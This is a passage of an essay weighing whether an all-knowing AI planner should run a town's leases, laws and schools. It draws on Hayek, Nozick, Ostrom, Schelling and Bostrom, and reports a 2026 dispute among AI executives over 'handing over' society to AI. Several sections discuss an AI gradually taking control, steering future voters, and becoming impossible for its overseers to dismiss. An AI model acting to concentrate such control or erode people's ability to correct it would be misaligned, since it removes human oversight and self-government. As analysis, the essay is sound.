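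Hayek also wanted general rules. He argued that we should keep to rules that have served well on the whole, because we don't know what following them will lead to in a particular instance. An omniscient planner does know, so Hayek's reason would not apply to it. Yudkowsky's reason still would, because the residents need to be able to predict what the AI will do, however much it knows.

The AI couldn't meet that need without rules, even if it told the baker today every decision it will make about him over the next ten years. He would know what was coming, but he couldn't use the information to choose. To decide whether to buy a second oven, he has to know what the AI will do if he buys it and if he doesn't. An answer that covers all his options is already a rule, and he can use it only if it is short enough to grasp.

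Existing law does badly by that standard because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, no single person can know all of it. A comment under his essay proposes that anyone should be able to read the complete law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. That would still allow about seven million words of law, for a person who read every waking hour at 250 words a minute.

Another reader doubted that good rules could be so simple, since the rules people would want might be complicated enough to need an intelligence to apply them. A reply points out that judges already reason in complicated ways, and people can predict their decisions because they reason in similar ways. Most of us can guess what a judge will call careless driving, but we would find it harder to guess what an AI far cleverer than any judge would call careless. The AI might therefore have to apply the residents' idea of carelessness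 even where it had a better one.

### When the rule ruins someone

Stable rules sometimes give results that nobody likes. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagines a good person who drives carelessly and hits a loathsome person who was being careful. The rule makes the good person pay. The reader counts this in favour of precedent, because judges who know their decision will bind later judges have a reason to look for a good rule instead of favouring the party they like.

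Hayek accepted that freedom brings misfortune to people who are as deserving as those who prosper. But in his world nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. Suppose the law makes the owner of the higher side of a wall pay for repairs, and the AI foresees that this will bankrupt a particular widow next March. It could change the rule for her alone. If it doesn't, it has let her be ruined so that other people can plan.

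The town could avoid much of this by deciding separately who pays and who gets help. The court would still make her pay, but a public fund would support anyone whose income fell below a published line. Builders could then rely on the law of walls, and she would not starve. People who count on the fund may neglect their walls, but the council can adjust the size of this effect much as it would choose t.

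A fund is no use if the wall is going to fall on a child. Nearly everyone would want the AI to step in, whatever the rules were, and the council could publish an exception for saving lives. But with perfect foresight, that exception could override every rule, because almost any decision affects who will die when. Moving the baker might change the morning traffic so that a cyclist survives two years from now. The council would have to limit the exception to immediate dangers and accept later deaths that the AI could foresee.

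Towns already accept something similar when they let cars go faster than walking pace. They know that some people will die but not who, and the decision would be much harder if they did. So the more a planner knows, the harder it is to defend keeping a rule in the cases where it does harm. Predictable leases justify some lost income, but they probably don't justify the cyclist's death.

### Who may change the aim

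The residents set the AI's aim through an elected council. This matters in Pettit's theory because a government can restrict people's choices without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it.

That control is rather loose in the town. If elections come every four years, the AI carries out 48 rounds of revision between them. The elections also settle only the weights in the index, such as how much safety counts relative to income. The baker could have approved of every weight and still had no say in where his shop went. A right to appeal a particular decision to people with the power to reverse it would protect him better than another vote on the weights.

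Full foresight also makes it hard for the AI to stay neutral about its own aim. It designs the school, and it knows how each possible design would affect how the children vote as adults. Even if it has no wish to influence them, whichever design it chooses will make some future changes to the index more likely than others. A human school board influences future voters too, though it seldom knows how. The town could reduce the problem by not giving the AI control of the school.

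Even if every resident had signed an agreement to let the AI decide, they would still have a master, and their children would not have signed. Consent counts for more when people can withdraw it. A surgical patient puts herself entirely at someone else's mercy, but only for one purpose and a few hours. After twenty years of the AI, perhaps nobody in town would remember how to allot shops or settle a quarrel over a wall. The council would still have the legal right to dismiss the AI, but it could hardly risk using it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raises the same worry in his post *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which opens with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that political power may become centralized along with economic decisions.

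Residents could also leave, as Nora does at the end of the play. A right to leave protects people only against losses larger than the cost of leaving. If moving would cost the baker a year's income in lost customers, he will put up with almost any treatment that costs him less. He also needs somewhere to go, and in an AI-optimized civilization the next town has the same planner, unless the society is a framework of many communities with different rules.

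### The handover dispute of November 2026

A related argument arose among AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI executive Dean Ball told a Harvard audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people shared this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, and he urged his listeners to reject it (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). In November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own view and not necessarily the company's.

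Some people think living under such a planner would be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning roughly that it shared human values. Alexander's AI resembles the town's planner without the council. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

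On November 22, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted "people to have the agency over the future".

Neither man named a rival, but Mills (2026) named Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published in Axios on November 25. Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Some employees reportedly believe that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Mills used an analogy with self-driving cars to explain the reasoning that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters,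 refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February Amodei had said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued in public for human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

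Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions did not justify giving up self-government. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

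Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but his view was "mixed" on letting it do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him in criticizing the slogans.

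Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with what Amodei has always said in public. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

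The executives' stated positions on governing are close together, but it is less clear that anyone can keep governing separate from tasks. Setting a rent, drafting a judgment and regrouping a class are all tasks, and the town's AI came to govern by doing many of them. A self-driving car doesn't cross Amodei's line because it obeys traffic laws that people made, its passenger chooses where to go, and most passengers could still drive. The town's AI, however, can rewrite the lease law it works under, and the residents may have forgotten how to manage without it.

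The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. The town's council could reach that position without ever voting to hand over control. It would still set the index's weights every four years, but no councillor would understand the town well enough to know which weights to change.

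## The case for planning: harmful orders that nobody designed

If the town stopped using its AI, the residents would get their unplanned order back, including the bad parts. Segregated neighbourhoods and crippling customs can arise just as spontaneously as the languages, common law and lively streets that defenders of spontaneous order usually cite. Sometimes nearly everyone involved wants to be rid of the pattern, but none of them can change it alone.

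### Seventy people in a row

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) modelled a line of 35 people of one kind and 35 of another, in random order. Each person looks at the four nearest neighbours on either side and is content if at least four of the eight are of his own kind. Anyone who is discontented moves to the nearest place that would satisfy him, squeezing in between two others. Everyone in the model would be content in a neighbourhood that was half and half.

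At the start, 26 of the 70 were discontented. Each move also changed other people's neighbours. Suppose someone has exactly four neighbours of his own kind, one of them leaves, and the line closes up so that a person of the other kind comes within range. He now has only three, so he moves too, which may leave somebody else with too few. After two rounds everyone was content, and the line consisted of six solid blocks of between 6 and 16 people. On average, 81.5% of people's neighbours were now of their own kind, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbours of the other kind.

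Schelling found much the same on a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty. When everyone wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours eventually outnumbered unlike ones by about four to one or more, but the ratio stayed below 1.5 when everyone wanted only about a third.

The people in the line could have been content without segregation. If the two kinds had alternated, exactly half of each person's neighbours would have been of his own kind, except near the ends, and that was just enough to content them. But if one person in the middle leaves town, the four nearest people of his kind are each down to three like neighbours out of eight, and people start moving. A planner could set up the mixed arrangement and repair it after each departure. The residents can't do this separately, since each controls only where he himself lives. The planned neighbourhoods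 in Tanzania's cities also gave people something they could not have arranged one by one.

The model is much weaker as an account of how cities actually became segregated. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out that the model shows preferences alone could segregate a city, but not that they did. The notes in *The Schelling Model* (2012) call it extremely beautiful but say it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. Schelling thought that organized discrimination and income differences might deserve more attention. Where officials or landlords drew the boundaries, segregation was a planned harm, which counts against planners.

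Brian Hayes (2013), writing in American Scientist, describes later mathematical work on the line. In one version, people who would accept being a local minority of 40% end up in longer solid blocks than people who insist on half, because the stricter people quickly form many small blocks that stop one another from growing. A council that persuaded residents to be slightly more tolerant could therefore make segregation worse. Hayes also warns that small changes to the rules of movement can change the results a great deal, so a planner would have to find out which version their town resembled.

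### A custom that families could not drop alone

For about a thousand years, many Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet. When a girl was about six to eight, her mother bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole toward the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage day and night to mould it to about four inches long. The binding was extremely painful for the first six to ten years, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. In 1835 between 50 and 80% of women had bound feet, depending on the place.

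*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) argues that families kept binding their daughters' feet because each expected the others to do the same. Suppose that a good marriage is worth 10 to a family, that binding does 6 worth of harm, and that no man will marry a woman with natural feet while other families still bind. A family that binds gets 4, and a family that refuses gets 0. If every family stopped, each would get 10, but a family that stopped first would drop from 4 to 0.

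The campaigners' solution was a pledge. Parents promised not to bind their daughters and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Let p be the share of sons whose parents have pledged. An unbound daughter can then expect 10p, and a bound one 10(1 − p) − 6, so refusing to bind is better when

10p > 10(1 − p) − 6,

or p > 0.2. With these invented figures, once a fifth of the sons are covered, other families have a reason to join, and each new pledge makes the reason stronger.

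Missionaries founded the first pledge society in 1874, and a Chinese one founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, foot binding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. In Taiwan, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68% in 1905 to 11% in 1920.

On Mackie's account, an order that nobody designed did terrible harm for centuries, until voluntary societies ended it within a generation through deliberate coordination. Mackie says that the Manchu emperors threatened severe penalties in 1665 and failed completely. *How moral progress happens* instead describes a ban proposed in 1664 that the government withdrew and an imperial condemnation in 1838 that nobody enforced, so the emperors may hardly have tried. The town's AI could do what the societies did, but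 faster and without forcing anyone. It could ask every family in confidence whether they would stop if a fifth of the others did, and then publish the total.

Later evidence casts doubt on the marriage explanation. *Economic correlates of footbinding* draws on interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women from inland, mostly rural China. Women who had done handicraft work as girls, especially for sale, were more likely to have had bound feet. Women who had known of a ban as girls were no less likely to have had them bound. Earlier research had found that for most women binding made no significant difference to whether they married or married into a better-off family, although they believed it did. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) still models binding as a way of competing for husbands that reduced women's labour.

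The interviews include few women from elite families and none from the coastal cities where the campaign was strongest, so Mackie may be right about those places. But if parents bound their daughters' feet to keep them at the spinning wheel, the parents were not trapped by the custom. They gained from the work while the girls suffered, so a pledge would have offered them nothing. A planner that counted children's health in its index would then have had a stronger reason to intervene than it would under Mackie's account.

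### Has survival tested the old rules?

Hayek defended inherited rules against people who want to redesign them. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) and earlier works, he argued that groups which happened upon better rules grew richer and more numerous, and displaced or absorbed other groups. On his account, the rules that survive have passed a test, even if nobody can say what they are for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts a cautious form of this idea. It says that customs which badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which roughly limited how harmful a custom could become.

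The limit must be very rough if it allowed foot-binding, which began when China's capitals were the largest and richest cities in the world. Group selection acts on whole ways of life, so a successful society can keep a cruel custom along with its useful ones.

Hayek's critics also doubt that group selection works as he described. The economist Viktor Vanberg objected in 1986 that a person who breaks a costly rule does better than neighbours who keep it, so rule-breaking should spread inside the group long before the group can benefit from the rule. Punishing rule-breakers can solve this problem, but punishment can sustain a useless rule just as well as a useful one. Group selection is also slow. In 1995 the anthropologists Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea had died out to estimate that it would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to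 spread one beneficial custom.

Hayek did not think every surviving rule was good, and he allowed people to criticize any one of them in light of the rest. Read this way, his argument puts a modest burden of proof on reformers. It is most convincing for rules such as keeping promises, where a group does well because its members do well.

### What competition uses up

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander made the case for trusting a fully aligned AI to choose humanity's direction. He uses the name Moloch, a devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, for competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves nobody better off.

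One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs its owner $300 a month. If k farms run no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − k. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off gains $299 whatever the others do, and if they all switch off, they all earn nothing.

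Alexander thought that the same thing happens whenever people compete hard for one thing, because those who sacrifice everything else for it will win. Carlsmith similarly says in a lecture that whoever has the most power wins a competition, and that anyone who can trade some goodness for more power improves his chances. Alexander believed that spare resources and physical limits had protected people from the worst of this, and that technology would remove much of that protection. The only lasting remedy he could see was what he called a gardener, a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to stop the competition.

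A gardener is more than the filter problem requires. The owners could sign a contract with fines, and Nepalese farmers who shared canal water dealt with a similar problem themselves. Alexander would reply that owners who made such an agreement would still face competition from outside it. If filters make the lake's fish more expensive, an unregulated lake across the border can take its customers.

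Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had made that argument for the whole of humanity. It argues that we can't trust evolution just because it has produced conscious, intelligent beings. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone asking about it would be living on a planet where it survived. Our good record therefore doesn't show that the odds were good, and even good odds in the past wouldn't guarantee a good future.

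Bostrom imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and begin to buy skills from specialist suppliers, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. This could end in an immensely rich society with nobody conscious in it. In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious, but love, games and art no longer help anyone compete, and nonstop drudgery replaces them.

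Art might survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts this, because an auditor could certify a person's abilities more efficiently, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on borrowers' watches.

Bostrom also distinguishes dying out from falling behind. Suppose the wealth of people who take evenings off grows by 2% a year, and the wealth of an equally rich group who never stop working grows by 3%. After 500 years the first group will own less than 1% of the total, though it will be about 20,000 times as rich as when it started. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other 99% could have gone to something worthwhile. Many people would accept that outcome, but they would have more reason to worry about his further point, that the richer group might not go on respecting their property.

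A single country could tax the drudges and subsidize the people who take evenings off, but it would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, could control the process. It might be a world government, a machine or even a shared moral code that enforced itself, and it could leave most of life unregulated. He claims only that we have no strong reason to rule out his scenarios, not that they are likely. His argument also doesn't support a planner for one town, because the town would have rivals too.

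### Losing influence without anyone planning it

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

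If AI does most of the work, this support weakens. A company that insists on human managers loses to one that does not, and a government that keeps human officials falls behind its rivals. People could lose most of their influence without anyone planning it, through a series of decisions that each seemed sensible. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and each system does exactly what its owner asked.

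This is a serious problem for anyone who rejects the town's AI hoping to keep society unplanned. The shopkeepers might get their leases back and then, one by one, let AI agents run their shops because the shop next door had done so.

But planning doesn't clearly solve the problem. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say this only shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which AI also puts under pressure. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

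Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking organize, and the expectation of advanced AI could itself set off conflicts that change how it develops, as a rumour can cause a bank run. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička is right that opposition has succeeded many times in history, so people's loss of influence isn't inevitable. But opposition needs coordination too, and opponents of foot-binding argued against it for centuries before they found a method that worked.

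### Banks on the planned economy

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks defended planning more boldly in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). The Culture, the setting of many of his novels, is a society spread across the galaxy where benevolent machines called Minds handle administration and nobody has to work for a living. Banks wrote that a planned economy could be more productive and morally better than one left to market forces, a view he knew was unfashionable.

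He saw the market as a form of evolution, since it tries everything and keeps what succeeds. His moral objection was that it is blind to the difference between leaving spare material unused and leaving a conscious being to suffer. Intelligence can look further ahead than the next mutation and work toward a goal. The market "merely shines", he wrote, whereas a plan "lases", concentrating the same inventive energy in one direction like a laser.

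Banks's comparison of planning to a laser assumes that the planner knows where to aim, and Hayek argued for discovery on the grounds that nobody does. The Minds are also wise and kind only because Banks wrote them that way. His moral objection to markets doesn't depend on the fiction, however, because real markets also give more weight to the wants of people with more money. Defenders of markets usually answer this objection by adding a welfare system, which is itself a planned order.

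The town would not have satisfied Banks. He thought that citizens in real planned economies had never had a continual and decisive part in choosing the goals and designing the plans, and an election every four years is much less than that. In the novels, the Culture also has many Minds, which argue with one another, and groups that disagree can break away.

### May later generations differ from us?

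Alexander's gardener would protect human values from being competed away, but the economist Robin Hanson is far less worried about losing them. As Carlsmith reconstructs his view, Hanson expects our descendants' values to become very different from ours even without AI, because values have always changed, mostly through competition, accident and economic growth, and much less through reflection. He argues that since we are glad the ancient Greeks did not lock in their values, we should not try to lock in ours.

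Carlsmith replies that being glad proves very little. Almost everyone is glad to have their own values, and beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we had not prevented them from existing. He would rather ask whether the Greeks, after full reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. Perhaps Aristotle could have come to see that slavery is wrong, in which case stopping later people from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson cannot rely on this answer, because he denies that reason caused much of the change in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after understanding everything, then leaving our successors alone, as the Greeks left us, means accepting a future that would horrify us in the same way.

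Carlsmith is still uneasy about steering what later people will value, and thinks Hanson's concern about it has some merit. Carlsmith's lecture helps explain this unease. People who trust neither nature nor intelligence to produce good results will want to control events themselves. If they also believe that a powerful enough agent pursuing slightly different values to the limit would create a very different world, they can't safely leave control even to a best friend or mother. Everyone who accepts the argument for a gardener therefore has a reason to want one with their own values. The gardener was meant to end the competition between them, but they start competing again over who appoints the gardener.

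The town does not have to choose between Hanson and the gardener. The council could ban a custom that cripples children and still let those children grow up to hate the music its members love. The council would find it harder to decide what to do about a change that spread because people who resisted it lost their jobs, if their children then sincerely welcomed it.

### A mistake with no rival to expose it

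Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one would face no criticism from other countries. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might reduce some dangers and increase others, including the danger that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

Foreign critics mattered in China's campaign against footbinding. The Manchus, several minorities and the missionaries did not bind their daughters' feet, so anyone could see that women with natural feet walked about, married and had children. The anti-footbinding societies also publicized what other countries thought of the custom. If one planner had prescribed footbinding everywhere, there would have been no women with natural feet for comparison.

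Suppose ten towns each write their own law on walls, and each has a one in ten chance of making a serious mistake. On average one town suffers, and the average is the same if a single planner with the same chance of error writes one law for all ten. But the chance that all ten towns get a bad law is one in ten under the planner and one in ten billion if the towns decide independently. A town that makes its own mistake can therefore almost always copy a better law from another town.

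The advantage of having ten separate towns disappears if they all ask the same AI model for advice. A single planner that makes far fewer mistakes could also be worth the risk, at least for mistakes that people can notice and undo. Competition also drives the fish farmers to switch off their filters. The independence that lets one town expose another's error also lets it undercut the other's standards. Hayek focuses mainly on the first effect and Alexander on the second. The danger of letting only one planner try things is greatest for laws like the law of walls, where a neighbour's success harms nobody, and smaller for pollution.

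### Is it only attachment to what we have?

Someone who dislikes the idea of a planned town may just dislike change. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for this called the reversal test. The encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom* describes it as a way to separate valid criticisms of a proposed change in a human trait from mere resistance to change. For instance, if people say it would be bad to raise intelligence, we ask whether it would be good to lower it. If they reject that too, they need to explain why the present level would be the best one.

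The test also applies to planning. We can ask a resident who thinks the AI should plan no more of the town whether the town should have less planning than it had before the AI arrived, with no school timetable, building code or public sewers. Most people would say no, and would then have to explain why the amount of planning they grew up with was about right.

Hayek easily passes Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, because he wanted less planning than the governments of his time were doing. Cohen admitted to a bias in favour of existing things and defended it. Others who prefer the current level of planning can reasonably answer that change takes resources and that some changes are hard to undo. Bostrom and Ord accept both as possible reasons for keeping the status quo. But a person can also consistently want more planning for sewers and less for slang, because planning isn't a single quantity.

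Bostrom and Ord also proposed a second test, in which a disaster changes conditions and people act to offset it. Suppose a flood wrecks the market street, and the council lets the AI allot the shops to keep trade at its old level. Once the damage is repaired, the AI's methods make the street work better than it ever did. Should the council now dismiss the AI to return to the old level?

There is no reason to dismiss the objection that planning would make bread more expensive or deliveries slower. Residents who still object on those grounds are probably attached to what they are used to. A shopkeeper who complained before the flood that the AI could take his shop whenever its calculation changed would have the same complaint afterwards, even if business was good.

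## Designing the rules and leaving the outcomes open

The shopkeeper would have less to complain about if the AI wrote the lease law but had no say in who got which shop. Many critics of planning would accept a planner that sets general conditions and lets an order grow within them, and Hayek recommended something similar.

### The gardener and the craftsman

At the end of his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek said that policymakers should work like gardeners rather than craftsmen. A craftsman shapes his material into the result he wants, while a gardener can only "cultivate a growth by providing the appropriate environment" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2015).

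Hayek's reason was that nobody can know all the relevant facts. In a market, the result depends on how particular people are connected and on what each of them knows, so an economist can predict the general pattern but no single price. Hayek compared this to a ball game between well-matched players, whose result we could predict only if we knew things like each player's state of attention. He thought a computer could easily calculate the result if somebody had all the facts. He also mentioned the sixteenth-century Spanish schoolmen, who held that the exact price of a thing depends on so many circumstances that only God can know it.

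Hayek's advice to plan like a gardener rather than a craftsman is good for a planner that knows too little, but it doesn't explain why a planner that knows enough should leave outcomes open. A gardener who could predict how every twig would respond to every cut could shape a tree as exactly as a carpenter shapes a chair, and bonsai growers already come fairly close.

### Filtering instead of designing

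Robert Nozick favored leaving outcomes open because people differ, a reason that depends less on ignorance. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed people as unlike as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and doubted that any one kind of society would be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which anyone may try to found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave. A community may be as strict as its members like, and may even abolish private property among them, but it can't force them to stay.

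Nozick contrasted two ways of arriving at a good society. People can design one by describing the result and then building it, or they can filter, starting with many attempts and removing those that fail a test. Filtering suits people who cannot say exactly what they want but know some things they will not accept. In the town, the council might publish a short list of things no law of walls may do, such as leave a dangerous wall standing, and let each street write its own law. Residents would then judge these laws by moving, staying or copying the street next door.

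An AI with perfect foresight could predict at the start which laws would survive, so it would not need the filter to find them. But people would still have reason to want the right to leave, because the best law for a street may not suit everyone who lives there.

Nozick admitted that moving is expensive in real life and that a community might keep its members ignorant of the alternatives. Children are a harder problem, because a six-year-old girl whose community binds feet cannot leave it. The framework therefore needs its own rules to protect her, and somebody has to decide what those rules are.

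### Ostrom's conditions

Elinor Ostrom studied people who mostly stayed where they were and made rules together. Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best fishing sites until, in the 1970s, they began to draw lots for them every September. Each day after that, every boat moved one site east until January and then one site west, so everyone had a turn at the good sites. They hardly needed inspectors, because the rightful user of a site would arrive that morning and find anyone who had taken it.

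From cases like this, Ostrom drew up a list of conditions in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Shared resources tend to last under local management when:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
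5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments let users make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, local bodies work within wider ones.

The last condition leads to what Ostrom called a polycentric order, which has many partly independent decision-making centres under some shared rules. It need not be private, since higher levels can set standards and redistribute income, as Fernández Salguero notes. The best size for a centre depends on the job. Ostrom and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized American police forces often did better than large ones at patrols and answering calls, but crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

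The town's AI gives shopkeepers no say in changing the rules of the market street and doesn't let them make their own. It would be an excellent monitor, however, and the council could make it accountable to the shopkeepers. Ostrom's evidence comes mainly from fisheries, pastures, forests and canals whose users depended on them for a living, so it is only suggestive about a town of twenty thousand.

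### A patchwork of norms

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply polycentric order to AI itself. They think courts, conventions and habits of compromise hold societies together while people continue to disagree about ethics. They reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information, and they conclude that no single set of values should govern every AI system.

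Under one proposal, a company supplies a general model with basic safety limits, and different communities adapt it to their own norms. Each version needs information about where it is being used and by whom, since a joke that suits a comedy writer may be out of place at a technical help desk. It keeps adjusting as people approve or disapprove of what it does. Users, developers, platforms and regulators each control part of its behaviour.

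This would suit the town's chapel, playground and market better than one AI with one manner. But Leibo and colleagues go too far when they decline to assume that people will converge even on what we ordinarily call facts. Two communities may never agree on who should repair a shared wall, but whether it stands does not depend on what they believe about it. Leibo and colleagues also let communities customize their AI only within "broader societal constraints", and a dispute over a custom like foot-binding is a dispute about what those constraints should be.

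### Economies of AI agents

Markets in which AI agents trade with one another may form without anybody planning them. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify such markets by whether they emerged or were designed, and by how easily events inside them spread to the human economy. They think we are heading for an undesigned one with few barriers around it. Automated trading probably helped set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and they fear that a similar failure among AI agents could spread to the human economy.

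Tomašev and colleagues would rather design the market's rules in advance. One idea, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is to give every user the same amount of a special currency and let their agents bid for shared resources such as computing power. Suppose two residents have 100 tokens each. One pays 70 for the town hall on Saturday night, and the other pays 40 for a delivery bay on Monday morning. If the first would rather have had the bay and 60 tokens left over, her agent could have bid more than 40 for it. So when the bidding ends, nobody should prefer anyone else's combination of purchases and remaining tokens to their own. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly with the same budget.

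They also propose "mission economies", which use the currency to reward work toward a public goal. Critics of earlier missions complained that governments oversimplified the goal and favoured particular industries. A mission to reduce quarrels in the town would reintroduce much of the AI's index and add bidding to it.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, describes a society in which each person has an AI agent that bargains for them. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that suited both if bargaining cost nothing. Bargaining usually costs too much, so governments make blunt rules instead. Krier expects agents to make it almost free. If your child has asthma, your agent would quote a high price for diesel trucks to use your street, and a truck's agent would either pay you and your neighbours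 or choose another route. If a neighbour was in labour, everyone's agents would lower the price to let her through.

A developer who wanted to put up an ugly building would need the agreement of every homeowner nearby, and any one of them could hold out for a huge payment. Krier suggests that the owners form a club in which each privately enters the least they would accept. The club then makes one offer and pays every member the same price. He says this makes it best for owners to answer honestly, but the owner with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating it. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, all three will agree only if the common price is at least $30,000. The third owner can enter $35,000 and gain $5,000 if the developer still pays. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive.

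Somebody must also decide what rights people have before they bargain. If residents have a right to quiet, the bar pays them for its noise, but if the bar has a right to make noise, the residents pay it to be quiet. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He would keep the state as a "framework guarantor" that enforces contracts and bans the sale of some things, such as the means to make a pandemic.

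The proposal leaves control with many people and would use more of their local knowledge than the town's AI does. It could still weaken the street life that Jane Jacobs admired. Neighbours get to know each other when they have to knock on a door about noise, and they would have less reason to knock if their agents had already settled the matter for forty cents. *gradual paths to collective flourishing*, a sympathetic essay, also questions why Krier relies so heavily on personal agents, since AI could help people coordinate in many other ways.

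### Paying for results

In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman propose AI intermediaries that buy on behalf of many people at once. They think markets go wrong because contracts pay for what is easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, rather than what buyers hoped to get.

Their example is car repair. The intermediary asks drivers what they want, groups those with similar needs, and invites garages to bid for the whole group. A garage names a low price for a repair that fails and a high price for one that lasts. The intermediary gives more work to garages that are confident and have a good record, checks the results, and can lend them money while they wait to be paid. Suppose a garage may choose between a flat $380 and a contract that pays $500 if the car runs well for two years and $200 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that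 the repair lasts, the contract is better for the garage when

200 + 300p > 380,

or p > 0.6. A good garage will take the contract and a poor one will avoid it, so the bids themselves reveal something about quality. Airlines already buy engine maintenance on similar terms.

The institute planned to test the idea in the social lives of 200 people by paying the organizers of events that they found meaningful. The Cosmos Institute objects that prices would depend on "a system's approximation of a person's approximation" of a good life, and that most people would never inspect the system's version. It also doubts that choosing among intermediaries with rival theories of what is good for you is better than choosing among products.

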